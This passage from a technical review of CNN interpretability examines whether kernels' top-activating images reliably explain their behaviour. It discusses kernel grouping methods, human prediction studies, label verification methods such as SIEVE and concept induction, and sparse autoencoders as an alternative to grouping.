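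*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021) describes a simpler method that fixes the groups before training and rewards kernels in the same group for responding in the same regions. A second training term encourages each kernel to respond in one compact area, and a third shrinks whole groups that are not needed. In AlexNet trained on the Places365 scene photographs, the method raised the number of distinct labelled concepts that kernels matched, summed over five layers, from 130 to 185. The term that shrinks groups reached 173 by itself, so the other two added only 12. The test counts the concepts that individual kernels match, but does not check whether the kernels in a group match the same concept.

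### Networks that are already trained

Like Elite BackProp, the grouping loss changes the weights, so the groups cannot explain the original network. Starting from the original weights doesn't solve this, because the further training is meant to change what the kernels respond to.

The clustering step can be used alone on a trained network. *HSCP* (2025), a method for shrinking networks that identify drones, applies spectral clustering to the similarities between channels and treats channels in the same cluster as redundant. But spectral clustering returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the kernels form natural groups. For example, in Huang and colleagues' standard models, which lack the grouping loss, the same clustering gave a coherence of 0.610 on CUB, and fewer than half of the kernels relevant to a typical concept were in its main group.

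## Do top images show what a kernel does?

Nearly every method so far compares kernels through their top images, whether it uses feature maps, patches or captions. The main exception is Compositional CNNs, which compare kernels on every training image. Using only top images is reliable only if a kernel's strongest responses are representative of its other responses.

### Predicting responses from top images

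If top images explain a kernel, a person who has seen them should be able to predict how it responds to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1. For each kernel, participants saw nine images that activate it most and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

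Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 73% of the time when shown a single top photograph and 91% of the time when shown nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs. People with experience of CNNs did no better than others.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* to test whether larger networks are easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so fewer of them might need to represent several concepts. They tested 767 units from nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. With real photographs, people scored about 80%, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also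 called Inception V1), which was almost ten years old.

Part of that 80% comes from elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced each unit's top images with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry little information about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, presumably because they could rule out whichever photograph resembled the weakly activating references. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but subtracting the new baselines puts the transformer ahead by three or four points, so small differences between networks on this task mean little. Both networks are still well above their baselines, so top images help people predict strong responses.

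### Outside the top images

Both studies made the task as easy as possible by taking the two test photographs from the extremes of each unit's responses. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the task on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak of very strong responses, so the distribution gives no sign that the harder photographs produce a different kind of response.

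This would matter less if a kernel affected the network's output mainly through its strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that it does not. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss (the error that training minimises) on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A kernel's impact on an image, $I_k(x)$, averages the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total, with signs chosen so that a helpful kernel has a positive impact. The share of the kernel's effect that comes from its top images is then

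$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top }\beta}|I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all }x}|I_k(x)|}$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of images included. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the effect.

| Images included | Share of all images | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
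| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

In the last block, each of the top 15 images has about ten times the effect of an average image, but together they account for only 0.32% of the total effect. The measure may overstate the importance of the other images because it adds up absolute changes in loss, so thousands of tiny changes can outweigh a few that reverse the network's answer.

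The problem is serious for NeSyFOLD-G because it forms groups from ten extreme responses but also counts a group as active at moderate ones. If a group's norms follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, the cutoff for calling the group active is 1.3 times the mean. The group would then be active on 27% of images, or about 2,200 of 8,000 training images.

In one of Oikarinen and Weng's examples, neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones. Its top ten images would probably place it in a group of snow kernels, and photographs of dogs could then raise that group's norm. Other kernels are more consistent. Neuron 140, for example, responds to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varies with the level.

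Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a kernel by a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to the kernel's whole range of activations. The description of neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To test a description, they use a separate image-and-text model to estimate how likely each concept is to appear in a new image, then add up the weighted estimates to predict the kernel's activation.

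On 10,000 held-out images, the predictions for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. CLIP-Dissect, which labels a kernel from its most activating images, reached 0.19, the best result among three older methods. The older methods give each kernel only one description, so some of the improvement probably comes from using several concepts rather than from including moderate activations.

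Even the new descriptions capture little of what the kernels do. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced a kernel's activations with the predicted ones, the average score was 0.07, where always using the kernel's average activation would score 0 and a perfect prediction would score 1. The older methods scored about 0.02 or less.

### Testing labels on new images

Top images also don't show what causes a kernel's response; *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that they provide only correlational explanations. New images that match a proposed label, such as those generated in Describe-and-Dissect, are a stronger test because the label has to predict the kernel's response in advance.

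*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* describes a method, SIEVE, that does this with generated pictures:

1. Discard neurons without clear preferences, by requiring the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations to be at least about ten times the median.
2. Crop the top 20 images to their most active regions, sort the crops into clusters, and use CLIP to propose concepts for each cluster.
3. Generate pictures of each concept and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real images do. This share is the activation rate.

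Two concepts proposed for neuron 162 of a ResNet-18 were "small round beards", with an activation rate of 26%, and "curly dense coat", with a rate of 98%. The top images had therefore suggested at least one poor label.

On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. That comparison favours SIEVE, because the method discards labels that score below the initial average and then averages the rest. If four labels score 20%, 60%, 80% and 100%, their average is 65%, and discarding the first two raises it to 90% without improving any label. SIEVE's average without this verification step was 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect. Even that figure benefits from leaving out neurons without clear preferences.

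The generated pictures must also resemble the images the network normally processes. SIEVE's average was 75.5% for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images and 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture, so a low activation rate may mean that the picture is unsuitable rather than that the label is wrong.

A high rate doesn't prove that a label is specific, because a neuron that responds to almost everything will also respond to pictures of the labelled concept. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) test for specificity in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They studied 64 neurons in a fully connected layer of an Inception V3 trained on ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they compared the objects in images that activated it at 80% or more of its maximum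 with those in images that activated it at 20% or less. Software then used a hierarchy of concepts to find a label that separated the two sets.

They searched the web for up to 100 images of each label and used 80% of them to check the label. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of those images activated the neuron, and this confirmed the labels of 32 of the 64 neurons. They used the remaining images for a Mann–Whitney test, which checked whether a neuron's activations tended to be higher for images of its own label than for images of other labels.

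Of the 32 confirmed labels, 29 passed. The three that failed were "cars" for neuron 28, "plant" for neuron 40 and "field" for neuron 50.

| Neuron | Label | Mean activation, own label | Mean activation, other labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Crosswalk | 3.20 | 0.29 | < 0.00001 |
| 41 | Pole, handrail | 2.05 | 1.51 | 0.027 |
| 28 | Cars | 1.66 | 1.59 | 0.27 |

Neuron 28 had looked convincing on the first check, when 97.5% of car images activated it, but it responded almost as strongly to everything else. The standard behind the count of 29 is also slightly lenient, because with 32 tests at a significance level of 0.05, one or two labels could pass by luck. A common correction divides that level by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to about 0.0016, and three more neurons, including neuron 41, would fail.

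This procedure could also be used to check a group. Six of the confirmed neurons are labelled "snowy mountain", and all six passed the statistical test, even with the stricter threshold. They respond to the same concept in images that were not used to label them, which is better evidence for grouping them than similar top images alone. However, Sen Sarma and colleagues did not form groups, and the neurons they studied each produce a single number instead of a feature map.

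### Directions instead of single kernels

The methods above treat the kernel as the basic unit and try to describe it better. Another approach is to look for meaningful combinations of kernels. Like O'Mahony and colleagues' concept vectors, these combinations are directions in a layer's activation space, and each can have its own top images.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared single neurons with directions in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They averaged each of the layer's 256 feature maps to one number per image, then searched for directions in these numbers using several methods, including k-means, principal component analysis and a sparse autoencoder. They scored each neuron or direction by the average visual similarity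 between its top five images, as measured by another network.

K-means directions scored best, averaging −0.0159 on a scale with arbitrary units where higher is better. The best sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188, and single neurons scored lower than both.

Klindt and colleagues used k-means to cluster the images' activation patterns, which are the rows of a table with one row per image and one column per kernel. Kernel grouping clusters the columns, so their clustering does not test it.

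| Image | Red kernel | Round kernel | Green kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Red ball 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Green ball 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Green ball 2 | 0 | 9 | 8 |

With two clusters, k-means gives one centre at (8.5, 8.5, 0) for red balls and another at (0, 8.5, 8.5) for green balls, and the round kernel contributes to both. The round kernel's column has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with each of the other two, so a threshold of 0.8 would leave all three kernels separate. K-means combines kernels that respond to different properties of the same images, while grouping puts together kernels that respond alike.

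The scoring method may also favour k-means. Images near a cluster's centre have similar values for all 256 kernels, while a neuron's top images need only share one high value, so the cluster's images are likely to look more alike. The same gap appeared in an untrained network, so learned concepts cannot explain all of it. Training did shift what the directions captured from simple properties, such as colour, towards the images' classes.

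A second experiment by Klindt and colleagues has more bearing on grouping. They put every neuron's activations on a common scale, added those of each pair of neurons together, and scored the top images of the sum. A pair's synergy is its score minus the higher of the two neurons' own scores:

$$\text{Synergy}(a,b)=\mathrm{II}(a+b)-\max\left[\mathrm{II}(a),\mathrm{II}(b)\right]$$

Here II is the score from the first experiment. Most pairs had negative synergy, meaning their combined top images were less alike than those of the better neuron alone. More strongly correlated pairs did slightly better, which somewhat supports grouping similar kernels. The easiest neurons to interpret gained the least from being paired.

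Adding activations is similar to averaging the norms in a group, as NeSyFOLD-G does, so these results are a reason not to merge a clear kernel with others. But Klindt and colleagues tested all possible pairs, most of which no grouping method would combine. Repeating the calculation only for pairs above a similarity threshold would show whether grouping usually helps.

### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative to grouping

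A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that *NeuronEye* uses, learns a long list of directions and describes each activation vector with only a few of them:

$$e\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here $e$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant vector, $d_k$ is a direction, and most of the strengths $z_k$ are zero. Suppose a layer has a clock kernel, a cauliflower kernel and channel 1660, which responds to both. An autoencoder could learn the directions (1, 0, 1) for clocks and (0, 1, 1) for cauliflowers. With $b$ at zero, the activations (6, 0, 6) are 6 times the clock direction. Channel 1660 contributes to both directions, so we don't have to assign it to just one group.

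The disadvantage of autoencoders is that they produce more units. Colin and colleagues' autoencoders had ten times as many features as the layers they described, up to 7,680 per network. Someone who wants a short explanation still has to select or group these features.

It is also unclear how much easier sparse autoencoder features are to interpret than single neurons. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) call the evidence inconclusive in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They cite five studies that found the features unstable or unreliable and three that favour them over neurons, though those three examined language and protein models. For vision, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* argues that autoencoders do find features with a single meaning, based on an activation-weighted score of image similarity.

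Whether an autoencoder beats single neurons could depend on the measure used. Chiaburu and colleagues evaluated autoencoders trained on three vision models and found that the standard measures did not correlate with one another or with a new measure they tested. The new measure uses a language model to describe a feature and then predict its activations from captions of image patches.

Having more features does not guarantee clearer ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features to concepts that people had labelled, then changed particular attributes to check the matches. Autoencoders with more features sometimes did worse on this check.

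Colin and colleagues showed people nine top images for an autoencoder feature, heatmaps of where the feature was active, and a synthetic image. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2. Yet participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so a clear impression from top images can be wrong. The study did not test single neurons, so it cannot show whether the autoencoders made the networks easier to understand.

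### Making groups from top images safer

Using more images would make similarity scores more reliable. Suppose the similarity between two kernels' maps averages 0.75 over many strongly activating images, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over ten of those images chosen at random would exceed a threshold of 0.8 about 21% of the time, compared with less than 1% for 100 images. But using more top images would only partly solve the problem of moderate activations, since even the top 1,000 in Oikarinen and Weng's experiment accounted for less than 14% of the effect in the last block.

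A grouping method should therefore also sample images across the range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng divide each neuron's range into eight equal bands to chart its responses, and a grouping method could compare kernels separately in each band. Neuron 136 might have a similarity of 0.95 with a pure snow kernel in the top band but only 0.1 in a lower band full of dog images. The user could then keep the two kernels separate, or group them and raise the cutoff so that the group counts as active only at activations where its members respond to similar images. A higher cutoff would make the label more accurate but would miss some images with weaker signs of snow.

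This should extend only so far down the activation range. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* objects that low activations can make interpretations ambiguous, and nearly empty feature maps provide little evidence about similarity. For NeSyFOLD-G, the group's cutoff would be a sensible lower limit, because weaker responses do not make the group active.

One could test whether a group exists outside the sample that produced it by forming groups from half of the images and measuring the members' similarity on the other half. To test the label, one could adapt Chiaburu and colleagues' procedure, which describes a feature from five of its top ten images and tests the description on the other five plus five random images. For groups, the test should include images just above and below the cutoff, where mistakes are most likely. Testing hundreds of groups with people would be expensive, but *Measuring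 Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel, 2024) presents an automatic measure for single units that might be adapted to groups.

Held-out images from the same dataset still cannot reveal a concept that the dataset lacks, or separate two things that always appear together, such as the cabinets and walls in NeSyFOLD-G's group "cabinet4_wall5". Pictures of bare walls and of cabinets away from walls would show which of the two each kernel in that group responds to, or whether it responds only when both are present.
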